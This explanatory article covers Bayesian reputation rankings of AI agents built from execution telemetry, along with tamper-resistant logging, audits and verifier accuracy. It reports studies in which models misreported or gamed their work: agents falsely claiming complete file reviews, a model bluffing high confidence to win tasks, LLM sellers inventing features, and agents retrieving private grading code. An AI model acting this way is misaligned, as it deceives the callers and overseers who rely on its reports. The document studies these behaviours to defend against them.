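# Ranking AI agents by Bayesian reputation computed from execution telemetry, and its resistance to manipulation

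## Why agents are ranked on observed runs instead of their own claims

A Bayesian reputation is a probability distribution over how often an AI agent succeeds at a given kind of task. The publisher starts from a neutral guess and updates it using the successes and failures in records of the agent's past work. Marketplaces and registries can then rank agents by these distributions instead of by the agents' own claims.

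An AI agent is software, usually a language model with tools such as a browser or code interpreter, that works through a task in several steps. People now give tasks to agents they did not build, and agents pass parts of those tasks to other agents. The caller is the person, program or agent that hands over the task. An orchestrator is a caller that splits a large job into pieces and looks for a suitable agent for each, often in a public registry.

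A registry entry gives an orchestrator little information about how good an agent is. Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), under which each agent publishes a card listing its skills. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that neither has a field for how often the agent gets the answer right, so a reliable agent and a poor one can publish the same listing. In Mittal's hypothetical example, a planning agent assembling a contract review delegates the summary of the indemnification clauses (who must cover whose losses) to an agent from a registry. The summary comes back quickly and reads well, but it is wrong, and no error message appears. The risk of a wrong answer grows when agents depend on each other's output. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time,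 and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

Mittal's diagnosis comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from "lemons". Buyers pay only for average quality, good sellers withdraw because that price is too low for them, and average quality falls further. A developer who spends money on making an agent reliable is like the good seller. Mittal supports this analogy with a model but does not measure any actual registry. Still, the analogy explains why someone other than the agent has to supply the information about quality, and a reputation is one way to supply it.

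### From runs to a ranking

Suppose a marketplace lists three agents that read invoices and extract the total. The operator is whoever collects telemetry and publishes the ranking. Telemetry means the records made while an agent works, such as its tool calls, their results, errors, time and cost. A run is one agent's attempt at one invoice. After each run, a verifier marks a success or a failure. In this example, the verifier is a program that compares the extracted total with the correct one.

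Agent A has succeeded in all three of its runs, and Agent B has succeeded in 92 of its 100. Agent C has just registered and has no runs, but its listing gives a self-reported accuracy of 99%.

The operator starts with a prior, which is a distribution over each agent's success rate before any runs are counted. The simplest prior treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Updating it with the agent's runs gives the posterior, which serves as the agent's reputation. B's posterior is narrow and centred around 91%. A's leans towards high rates but is still wide, because an agent that succeeds only 60% of the time would get its first three invoices right about one time in five. C's posterior is still the prior, because the calculation doesn't use its claim of 99%.

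Sorting by raw success rate would put A first because its record is perfect. A cautious operator could instead use these distributions to sort agents by the success rate each exceeds with 95% probability, which is about 86% for B, 47% for A and 5% for C. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) similarly defines reputation in its model of labour markets for agents as the updated belief about an agent's abilities, given its history.

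### Manipulation and improvement

Agents and their developers will try to raise their scores, and a good ranking should encourage this when they do it by getting better at the tasks. Manipulation means raising a score without getting better at them. Agent A improves if its developer swaps in a stronger model and A starts reading smudged scans correctly. If the developer instead arranges for A to receive only clean one-page invoices, or deletes failed runs from the log, A's score rises but it reads smudged scans no better than before.

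An agent's score can rise without manipulation even when its ability stays the same. Suppose A takes on 97 more ordinary invoices and does as well as B. Its score climbs from 47% to the mid-80s. The score was low because the operator knew little about A, and the extra runs move it towards A's actual success rate. A rise is suspect when it carries the score above what a fair sample of callers' tasks would support.

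It can still be unclear whether an agent has improved. Training it on thousands of invoices like those in the marketplace improves it, while training it on the answers to a fixed set of test invoices does not, but the two may look alike from outside for a while. Zhang and colleagues' model separates self-improvement, an action that changes the agent's later abilities, from reputation, the market's belief about those abilities. In the simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), training also affects reputation directly, because an agent that spends a round on training receives a public benchmark score that feeds into its reputation even if nobody hired it that round.

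The crudest defence against manipulation is to make scores hard to move, but this also keeps an agent's score low after its developer fixes it. Ignoring agents' claims about themselves is unusual among defences because it completely blocks one kind of manipulation without this drawback, as long as the claims held little information to begin with.

### How well claims track performance

An agent can misjudge its own ability even when it has nothing to gain from exaggeration. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 93 software-repair tasks before attempting it. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the highest estimates and GPT-5.2 gave some of the lowest, yet both solved 80.6%. The paper then converted each model's estimates of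 success and cost into bids in simulated auctions against random price ceilings. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

For four of the six models, the estimates also did worse than a forecast that repeats the base rate of success for every task. The base rate is about the simplest thing anyone can compute from a log of past runs.

Agents' own claims could still be useful, because an agent may know something about a task that its record does not contain. Fradkin and Krishnan base their case for agent markets on this possibility, but their results so far support it only weakly. When they added a summary of a model's past results to its prompt, the average calibration error (the gap between stated and actual success rates) fell from 0.107 to 0.062. However, the profit that the auctions lost relative to perfect information fell only from 24 to 23 cents per task. A record corrects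 a model's general level of confidence but does not identify which tasks the model will fail, and a ranking built from records has the same limit.

Ranking agents by their written descriptions works somewhat better than ranking them at random. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT store and carried out 66,740 runs, which a language model graded. They then tested how well ranking software could recover the order of performance from the agents' documentation. On a measure where 100 means a perfect top five, random shuffling scored 51 on concrete tasks and the best methods scored about 65. Observed runs are better evidence than descriptions, but adding a few trial runs per agent helped little. Three of the four ranking methods improved by between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the fourth got 2.7% worse.

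A third kind of claim is the report an agent writes after the work, which can be compared directly with telemetry. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. It leniently counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the user, usually by claiming a complete review and otherwise by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Nobody had pressured the agents or told them to deceive, yet an operator who relied on their reports would have recorded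 many incomplete reviews as complete.

### The provenance paradox

Agents can also have an incentive to overstate their quality, and choosing agents by their claims is sometimes worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put their claims above everyone else's. The simulation routed 100 tasks under each of three rules, with a little random noise in the quality of each output. Picking an agent at random gave an average quality of 0.68. Picking the agent with the highest claim gave 0.55, because every task went to one of the three agents that overstated their quality. Picking the agent with the highest true quality gave 0.95.

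Random choice delivers the average quality of the pool, while choice by claims delivers the quality of whichever agent claims the most. Choosing by claims is therefore worse than random choice exactly when that agent is below average. To see how much this depends on the pool, Prakash ran 36 configurations with different pool sizes, shares of dishonest agents and degrees of inflation. Claims did worse than random choice in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of the agents inflated their claims by a medium or large amount. In the other 26, claims did at least as well as random choice, although they never matched routing by true quality.

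Prakash also tested the idea on real models, but the results are much weaker evidence. The pool held Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a second Haiku that a system prompt restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted Haiku claimed the highest quality. Over ten reasoning tasks, with Sonnet as the judge on a ten-point scale, routing by claims scored 8.90. Random routing and routing by verified quality, which always chose Sonnet, both scored 9.30. A random mix that includes the restricted Haiku should score lower than a router that always picks the best model. Either the ordinary Haiku did at least as well as Sonnet on these tasks, or ten tasks are too few to separate the rules. If ten are too few, the gap of 0.40 doesn't mean much either. Sonnet also graded some of its own answers.

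For telemetry, the more important limit is that the simulation uses each agent's true quality as its score under the third rule, which Prakash calls "attested" routing. The figure of 0.95 is therefore the result with perfect knowledge, a ceiling for any ranking. The simulation does not test whether an operator can get near that ceiling from a finite number of runs, with a verifier that makes mistakes and agents that adapt to being scored. Prakash does define a category for scores that a system measures from actual calls, which is effectively telemetry, but leaves it out of the experiments.

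In an earlier experiment, reported in *LDP* (2026), Prakash had a model combine three other models' answers, each with a confidence score attached. Noisy scores made the combined answers worse than no scores, which also suggests that relying on unchecked numbers is risky.

### Misstating confidence to win work

Prakash programmed the inflators to inflate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests whether a language model would do so by its own reasoning. In the game, a caller can do a task personally at a cost of 0.50 or pay an agent 0.10 to attempt it. Success is worth 1.00, so delegation makes sense when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows whether its chance is 85% or 15% and reports one of the two figures. It collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails. Between the game's two rounds, the caller updates its beliefs about the agent's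 honesty and ability, but it sees an outcome only if it delegated.

Honest reporting provably cannot be an equilibrium of this game. If callers believed every report, they would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing and would therefore bluff. Reputation restrains the agent somewhat but does not make it truthful.

They then put the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success each time, so that a false report could not be an honest mistake. Across 3,999 valid responses, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated a good chance. The rate of false high-confidence claims depended heavily on the prompt and reached 86% with other instructions.

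The experiment tested one model, and the prompt described it as a "strategic" agent whose signals need not match the truth and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The result shows that a model with a financial motive and permission to bluff will work out for itself that bluffing is profitable. A profit-seeking developer could create roughly the same conditions with a few lines of hidden instructions. The experiment does not establish that models inflate their claims unprompted.

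The second part of the study used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, the model was already overconfident, with average confidence 0.096 above its accuracy. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192, mostly because of an unexplained drop in accuracy and partly because stated confidence rose. More importantly for a caller, the model's confidence also became a weaker guide to which answers were right. Outside the game, its confidence was 0.285 higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, but inside the game the difference was only 0.139.

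Callers who learn to mark all claims down can recover only part of what they lose to distorted reports. Arghal and colleagues calculated the effect in the toy game, assuming that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round. A caller who took reports at face value lost 68% of the gains that honest reporting would have brought. About 71% of that loss remained even for a caller who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports. When strong and weak tasks produce the same claim, callers can't tell them apart by discounting the claim, so they need another source of information.

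### From ratings to telemetry

The statistical part of the remedy comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which proposed it for electronic commerce, where strangers had to decide whether to trade with each other. The method counts the positive and negative evidence about each party and converts the counts into a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown rate. The evidence was ratings. Jøsang's 2007 tutorial, *Trust and Reputation Systems*, described the basic idea of a reputation system as letting parties rate each other after a transaction, and listed resistance to manipulation by strategic agents as an open question.

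Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002), warned that people often rate strategically, and cited findings that eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggested that users returned favours and retaliated. A beta distribution fitted to such ratings can be precise and still measure politeness rather than performance.

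Recent systems for language-model agents keep the same arithmetic but change its inputs. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of debates among several agents, uses the 2002 method as a baseline but updates it with a measure of quality after each task, because its agents do not rate one another. In *MDForge* (2026), where agents design molecular dynamics simulations, an orchestrator keeps a beta posterior for each expert agent. The expert votes on a simulation before it runs. Afterwards, the orchestrator adds one to the expert's successes if the vote agreed with the outcome, or to its failures if it did not, and gives the expert more or less weight in later decisions.

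*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes ranking agents in open marketplaces by "proven, recent performance" and specifies the telemetry required. At regular intervals, each caller sends the marketplace a signed summary for every agent and task type it has used, with the number of calls, the number of successes, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. Prompts and answers stay private. The ranking algorithm is derived from Google's PageRank and also counts how often callers choose an agent, so it is not a pure posterior on success, and the paper tests it only in simulation. The ranked agent may confirm how many calls it received, but only the caller decides how many succeeded. The paper lists callers who inflate successes or invent calls among the main threats.

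## Recording runs where the ranked agent cannot alter the log

When Agent B extracts the total from an invoice, the record of that run can come from B itself, its caller, software between B and the outside world, the service that receives the result, or special hardware. Each record covers a different part of the run, and a different party could falsify it.

| Source of the record | What it covers | Who could falsify it | Cost |
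|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Everything, including prompts and the choice of tools | The agent, its developer, whoever hosts it | Almost none, since agent software usually keeps logs anyway |
| The caller | The request, the answer, the delay and the price | The caller | Low for counting calls, higher for checking answers |
| A gateway or runtime around the agent | The messages, tool calls, processes and files that pass through it | Whoever controls the machine | A few per cent of running time |
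| The service where the task takes effect | The calls that reached it and its response | The service | Small per call, but every service has to take part |
| Attested hardware | Which code ran | Whoever can break the hardware or steal its maker's keys | Special processors, and software adapted to them |

### Five places to record a run

Most monitoring today runs on the agent's side. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that commercial products collect their traces inside the agent's process or on the infrastructure of whoever hosts it. These traces help with debugging because they contain the prompts and the reasoning behind each tool call. They are poor evidence for a ranking because the code that misbehaves also writes the trace, and a developer who wants a better score can edit the file before sending it. Traces can also have gaps even when nobody is cheating. Zheng, Yu and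 colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, note that a single shell command can take an agent out of view of its framework's built-in logging.

Their own system records from outside the agent's code. It attaches small monitoring programs to the operating system's kernel, which every program must go through to start a process, open a file or use the network. It also reads the agent's exchanges with its language model where the encryption library handles them unencrypted. To connect the two streams, it checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and whether the reply contained the same file name or command. On three programming jobs with Claude Code, the monitoring increased running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks processes and files in the kernel, reports a slowdown of 0.2%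 to 3.5%.

Recording from outside the agent adds little overhead, but its reliability depends on who controls the machine. Zheng and colleagues call these boundaries tamper-proof, which is true only while the agent lacks administrator rights. If B's developer hosts B on a private server, the developer has those rights and could switch the recorder off. Kernel recording therefore suits a marketplace that runs the agents on its own machines.

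When the developer hosts the agent, the services that the agent calls are better placed to keep the record. In Sello, Figuera's proposed protocol, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt gives the action type, the time, a status (success, error or denied) and hashes of the input and output, short fingerprints that change if the data change. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The agent never holds the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and 467 bytes.

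Figuera acknowledges the gaps. An agent that calls no services leaves no receipts, and a service colluding with the agent's host can sign false ones. The log's keeper can return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and none did in 2026.

Using the receipts for ranking creates two more problems. Only the owner can decrypt them, so an owner who wants a high score could share only the favourable ones. And "success" in a receipt means only that the service carried out the call. If B posts an invoice total to an accounting system, the receipt records a success even if the total is wrong.

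Attested hardware addresses the risk that the developer has swapped or altered the software. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that protect code and data from the rest of the machine and can prove to an outsider which code is running. A recorder inside one could keep a trustworthy log even on the developer's own server. This proof doesn't establish whether an output is correct or which model produced it. *AI Identity* points to a separate technique for identifying the model.

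The agent being ranked can itself tamper with the evaluation. According to OpenAI, agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in 2026. Both the recorder and the verifier must therefore be isolated from the agent.

### Keeping the log intact

Someone could still change the log after the run. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this with a hash chain, a standard technique. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the match with the hash stored in the next one. The recorder also groups entries into batches and publishes a 32-byte fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, where even the keeper of the log can't replace it. This also protects honest agents, since an operator could otherwise quietly improve a favourite agent's history.

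In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and warn that once an attacker controls the host, new entries may be false. Missing entries are the bigger problem for a reputation, because a developer who can keep a failed run out of the log has no need to alter the log afterwards. An operator can make this harder by logging each task when the caller hands it over, before anyone knows the outcome. A run that never returns a result then stays in the log as an open entry, which the operator can count as a failure.

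### The OAT-Lite record

In an open marketplace, the operator often controls neither the agent's machine nor the services it calls, which leaves the caller to record the runs. Krishanamachari and Rajesh base their proposal on the caller's signed summaries. They name their protocol DOVIS after its five layers: discovery, orchestration, verification, incentives and semantics. For each reporting period, or epoch, a caller files a record called OAT-Lite (Open Agent Telemetry – Lite). An invented record about Agent B might look like this, ignoring for now the discounting of old runs.

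| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `epoch_id` | The reporting period: an hour inside a marketplace, a day in an open federation | One day in December |
| `caller_id`, `callee_id` | Who is reporting, and about which agent | A bookkeeping firm, Agent B |
| `task_id` | The task type, from a shared registry | Invoice totals |
| `n_calls` | Number of calls | 40 |
| `n_success` | Calls that the caller judged successful | 37 |
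| `sum_quality` | Quality marks from 0 to 1, added up | 36 |
| `sum_latency` | Total delay in milliseconds | 88,000 |
| `sum_cost` | Total cost in standardised credits | 20 |
| `sum_risk` | Risk marks from 0 to 1, added up | 0.8 |
| `schema_version` | The version of these definitions | 1 |
| `signature` | The caller's digital signature over the record | A string of characters |

A beta posterior on B's success rate needs only the 40 calls and the 37 successes. Dividing the other sums by 40 gives averages of 0.9 for quality, 2.2 seconds for delay, half a credit for cost and 0.02 for risk. Krishanamachari and Rajesh chose the fields to match the inputs of their ranking algorithm, AgentRank-UC.

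Sums let an operator combine reports from many callers without seeing any invoices, but they lose the details of individual calls. An average of 2.2 seconds could come from forty calls of about that length, or from 39 quick ones and one that hung for more than a minute. Worse, the record doesn't show which three calls failed, so the operator can't find out whether B failed on smudged scans or clean pages.

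The real counts are less simple than in the example because callers discount old runs before they report. Each record is a snapshot of everything the caller has seen of B on that task, with older calls counting for less (the recommended half-life is one to seven days). The operator treats a missing record as zero. Read literally, these two rules let a caller erase its earlier reports about B, including failures, by stopping its reports. An operator could prevent this by keeping the last snapshot and reducing its weight over time.

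### What signatures, acknowledgements and audits establish

DOVIS calls these records telemetry, but every outcome in them is only what the caller reported. This is reasonable, because the caller is usually the one who finds out whether the answer was useful. However, it moves the problem of self-reporting from the ranked agent to its customers, who have less to gain from exaggerating but may still gain something.

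The signature proves that whoever holds the caller's key sent this record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that B got 37 invoices right, because the caller could have written 40 and signed that just as easily. But it ties a false report to a lasting identity that the operator can punish, and it stops anyone else from filing reports in the caller's name.

The agent can add an acknowledgement, a signed count of the calls it received for each task type in the epoch. If callers report 500 invoice calls and B acknowledges 300, somebody has probably invented calls. But the acknowledgement doesn't identify callers, so the operator can compare it only with the total across all callers and can't tell from a mismatch whose count is wrong. If B acknowledges more calls than callers report, some callers may simply not have reported, since reporting is voluntary. The operator also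 has to convert the figures before comparing them, because B counts the calls of one epoch while callers send discounted totals that include earlier ones. The counts also agree if a friendly caller makes 40 real calls and reports 40 false successes.

The operator's remaining option is to audit a random 1% to 5% of the caller–callee–task triples in each epoch. Each triple covers one caller's dealings with one agent on one type of task. The operator can compare the caller's count with acknowledgements, ask for hashed identifiers of individual calls, or request proof from attested hardware. The first two checks establish at most that the calls took place, and the third can show which software handled them. To check whether B's totals were right, an auditor would need the invoices and B's answers, which OAT-Lite leaves with the caller to protect privacy. An operator who wants to audit successes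 must therefore require callers to keep that material and show it on request.

### How large a penalty has to be

Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that even rare audits make systematic cheating unattractive if penalties follow, but they do not calculate how large the penalties must be. Suppose a caller gains G from one false report and keeps it even if caught. The operator audits 2% of triples, every audit of a false report exposes it, and an exposed caller receives a penalty L. The expected penalty is 0.02 × L. A risk-neutral caller, who cares only about the average net gain, will refrain from lying only if 0.02 × L is greater than G, so the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain. The multiple is 100 at a 1% audit rate and 20 at 5%.

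If a caller repeats the lie in every epoch, the probability that an audit catches it within 50 epochs is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.64. Fifty epochs last about two days if callers report hourly and seven weeks if they report daily. Reaching a 95% probability takes 149 epochs, or almost five months of daily reports. The false successes count towards the ranking until an audit catches the lie.

These figures assume that an audit always exposes a false success. If it does so only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 200 times the gain, and the chance of catching the repeated lie within 50 epochs drops to 0.22. This is a serious objection to DOVIS as it stands, because its audits are better at detecting invented calls than invented successes.

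The available penalties are also limited. DOVIS can give a dishonest party's reports less weight, make the party less visible or suspend it, so a liar can lose at most the value of its account plus any deposit. If a caller barely uses its account, that may be far less than fifty times what it gains by lying. Larger deposits would help, as would auditing the most influential reports more often. Under uniform sampling, most audits check reports that hardly affect the ranking. An operator could instead audit 20% of the reports that lift an agent to the top, and the penalty for lying in those reports would then need to be only 5 times the gain.

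### Penalties when the operator never learns the truth

An audit cannot always establish what happened. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which language models write product listings and often invent features to win sales. The platform never learns which features are real. It sees only the complaint rate, which is noisy because some misled buyers don't complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

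Under their rule, called CARP, a seller's reputation r lies between 0 and 1. It recovers a little each round and loses

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate and c sets the general severity. The threshold τ forgives complaints up to slightly more than the rate that honest sellers attract by accident, which the platform estimates from the sellers with the fewest complaints. In the experiments it was about 7.5%. The slope λ, about 3.6, makes the same excess of complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with no reputation. The reason is that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often about false ones.

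Honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP. They kept 96% under Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation, which counts every mistaken complaint against the seller, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. An operator who ranks agents could adopt CARP's threshold so that a caller whose counts are slightly off, or an agent with an occasional unexplained failure report, isn't penalized for errors that honest parties also make. DOVIS already tolerates small discrepancies, but it gives no method for setting the limit.

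Forgiveness leaves room to cheat. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational liar who stays just below the threshold would still mislead 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The rule stops working when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. It also assumes that complaints are honest, even when mistaken. The simulation doesn't include callers who deliberately report false successes.

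In their results, the penalty alone barely changed how much the models invented, which also complicates the audit calculation. The models invented less when, after a drop in reputation, the software added a note to their prompt telling them that their last change was hurting them and that they should reverse it. With a version of the note that stayed in the prompt, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A risk-neutral liar responds to penalties by definition, but a language model may not detect them unless its developer, who presumably watches the ranking, builds the feedback in.

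### Where other proposed systems get their data

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) describes a registry in which platform software, rather than the agent or the caller, reports outcomes. This software, called an executor, passes the task to the agent, records telemetry such as delay and outcome, and sends the output to separate verifier computers. These check the output against a predicate, a rule that defines success. An agent must also complete a sample task inside attested hardware before it can be listed as verified.

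The design's inputs create weak points. An agent's developer picks the predicates from a library and specifies the outcome the agent claims to achieve, so the developer can choose an easy test. Reputation also depends on user ratings, which favours and retaliation can distort, as they did on eBay. The platform also supplies its performance data to people who trade tokens linked to agent projects, which gives token holders a reason to want good telemetry. Goenka and colleagues leave performance measurements and a study of attacks to future work.

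Three other proposals are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts are not standards, even if labelled as such, and the IETF tells readers to cite them only as "work in progress". They expire after six months at most, and two of the three already have.

The one draft still current is *ATEP*, the Agent Trust and Execution Passport (Stone, 2026). Under ATEP, a marketplace keeps append-only session logs, computes each agent's record from them, and signs the result so that other marketplaces can check where it came from. Success rate is completed sessions divided by all sessions ever started, so an agent can't improve its rate by abandoning a task halfway. An agent can't inflate these figures, but the marketplace could, despite the draft's claim that nobody can. The marketplace writes the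 log, marks sessions as completed and holds the signing key, so other marketplaces still have to trust it.

The trust tiers in the same draft discard much of this information because they depend on the number of sessions and not on the success rate. An agent that holds a cryptographic key and fails all of its first 50 sessions still reaches the "verified" tier, which allows it to fill in login forms. An agent's tier never falls automatically. At the highest tier, which requires 200 sessions and a manual review, verification of paid work becomes optional, so the marketplace may collect weaker evidence about these agents than about those in lower tiers.

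*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), an earlier draft that expired in September, also uses the platform's records, but only those from the last 90 days. It combines success in browser tasks with success in escrow payments, where the platform holds the buyer's money until the work is done. It counts only tasks that ended as verified or failed, which leaves abandoned tasks out of the success rate. Its signature relies on a secret shared between issuer and checker, so anyone who can check a certificate could also forge one. ATEP dropped this method in April for signatures that anyone can check with a public key. The SwarmScore draft lists ways to game the score, such as choosing easy tasks, back-dating transactions and buying from oneself through controlled accounts, but the section it cites for details covers a different subject.

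The Agent Quality Graph, which expired in November, again relies on the caller to record outcomes. In the sample record in Hori (2026), *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)*, a travel-planning agent delegates a hotel booking, judges the outcome itself and signs the record. A success adds 1 to the link between the two agents and a partial success adds 0.5, while a failure subtracts 0.5 and a timeout only 0.2. An agent that is about to fail therefore loses less by stalling until it times out. Since a failure subtracts half of what a success adds, any agent that succeeds more than a third of the time can also strengthen its links just by taking on more work.

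Hori gives more weight to outcomes that both sides have signed, which makes records harder to fabricate. But the hotel-booking agent has an incentive to sign only its successes. Its failures would then count for less, and its score would rise without any false reports.

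## Deciding what counts as a successful run

Agent B can open an invoice, read it, look up the supplier and post a total in four error-free tool calls, and still get the total wrong. Before an operator can count successful runs, someone has to define success, and a verifier has to apply that definition to each run.

### The whole task as the unit

The caller wants a correct total, so the operator should score the whole task as one success or failure. If the operator counted tool calls, B would get four successes for a wrong total, and it could get more by opening the file ten times. Calls within one task also tend to succeed or fail together, so counting them separately would make the posterior too narrow.

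The verifier's error rate has to refer to the same unit. In *VADE* (2026), two human reviewers regraded 60 finance and law answers that a language model had judged item by item. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the 632 items but on only 81.7% of whole answers, because an answer passes only if every item does. An operator who applied the item-level figure to whole tasks would underestimate the judge's error rate by a factor of more than five.

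It can still be unclear whether a task is done. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates process (how well the agent handled what it could control) from outcome (whether a reasonable user would consider the task done). An agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall can get full marks for process while failing on outcome. On one set of web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 63.5% of the time by process and 39.9% by outcome. Outcome suits a ranking better, because callers want to know how often they will get what they asked for. Excusing some failures would also give developers a reason to argue that most of theirs were unavoidable. Unrequested extras, such as a warranty added to the right product, usually count against the agent too.

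### Timeouts, cancellations and partial results

In the web benchmarks that Rosset and colleagues rescored, between 3.4% and 17.0% of runs never finished. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, fails in 13 and times out in 17. Its success rate is 70% if timeouts count as failures and 84% if the operator drops them. Counting them as failures is safer because an agent then gains nothing by stalling.

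Cancellations are harder to classify because the caller may no longer need the result or may have seen the run going badly. An operator could exclude tasks cancelled before the agent starts and count later cancellations as failures. A hostile caller could abuse this rule, so the operator would also need to watch for callers who cancel unusually often.

Sometimes the verifier returns no usable verdict. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, set a rule for this before collecting verdicts from language-model judges. The software retried an unreadable verdict once before counting it as a rejection, and it left runs lost to service errors as missing data. The first 15 errors from one judge fell on nine of the 250 tasks, so dropping unverified runs can change the mix of tasks behind a score.

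METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much a yes-or-no verdict can leave out about partial results. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review code changes without knowing who wrote them. The changes included 47 written by humans that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 this time, but on average judged them about 90% of the way to acceptance.

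An operator could give partial credit, so that a run scored 0.9 adds 0.9 to the agent's successes and 0.1 to its failures. The posterior would then describe average credit instead of the chance of a usable result. An agent that always finishes 80% of a job would score the same as one that finishes 80% of its jobs completely and does none of the work on the rest. A caller who needs finished work would prefer the second agent, so a fixed threshold for success is usually better.

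### Setting the criteria before the run

A verifier that sees the result before setting the criteria can choose criteria that fit the result. Rosset and colleagues found that a language model did this when it wrote and applied a scoring guide in one step, so they now have it write the guide from the task alone. Models also added requirements that the user had never stated, which penalised agents that had completed the task.

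Criteria can still allow for circumstances that nobody knows in advance. For a task to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the guide can include a criterion for each case, with only the relevant one used. The operator should also set rules for timeouts and cancellations in advance, since anyone who sets them afterwards can favour a particular agent.

### How accurate verifiers are

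The three broad types of verifier are programs, language-model judges and people. METR had project maintainers review changes by AI agents that had passed the projects' automated tests. Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts of their Universal Verifier and two earlier judges with human labels on two sets of web tasks. Li gave three judges code from 35 agents, without the test results, and compared their verdicts with those results.

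| Verifier | Source | Bad runs it passed | Good runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated software tests | METR | About half of the changes that passed were not fit to merge | Valid changes for 1 of 27 issues |
| WebVoyager's judge | Rosset and colleagues | 45% and 60% of failures | 24% and 12% of successes |
| WebJudge | Rosset and colleagues | 22% and 40% of failures | 33% and 12% of successes |
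| Universal Verifier | Rosset and colleagues | 1% and 8% of failures | 32% and 31% of successes |
| Three judges reading code | Li | Medians of 40% to 66% of failures | Medians of 10% to 22% of successes |
| Project maintainers | METR | Not measured | 32% of human changes accepted earlier |

Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they check only what their authors thought of. METR's figure of about half is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, but it includes changes rejected for poor style, and the agents it covers date from 2024 and 2025. A narrower study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), examined changes that passed the tests but behaved differently from the human solution, and found that 28.6% of them were certainly wrong.

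Program checks can also be too strict. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the web runs that experts considered successful, partly because the checks required exact wording. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar problem with software tests written for one particular solution. Checks carefully built for each task seem to do better. In *Back to Basics* (2026), such checks agreed with a model judge on 90.5% to 95.9% of runs, depending on the agent.

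Language-model judges accept varied wording, but they often accept failures too. None of the judges in *AgentRewardBench* exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs they marked as successful had failed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring a deployed transaction agent caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. An operator learns very little about the true failure rate when such a judge reports almost no failures.

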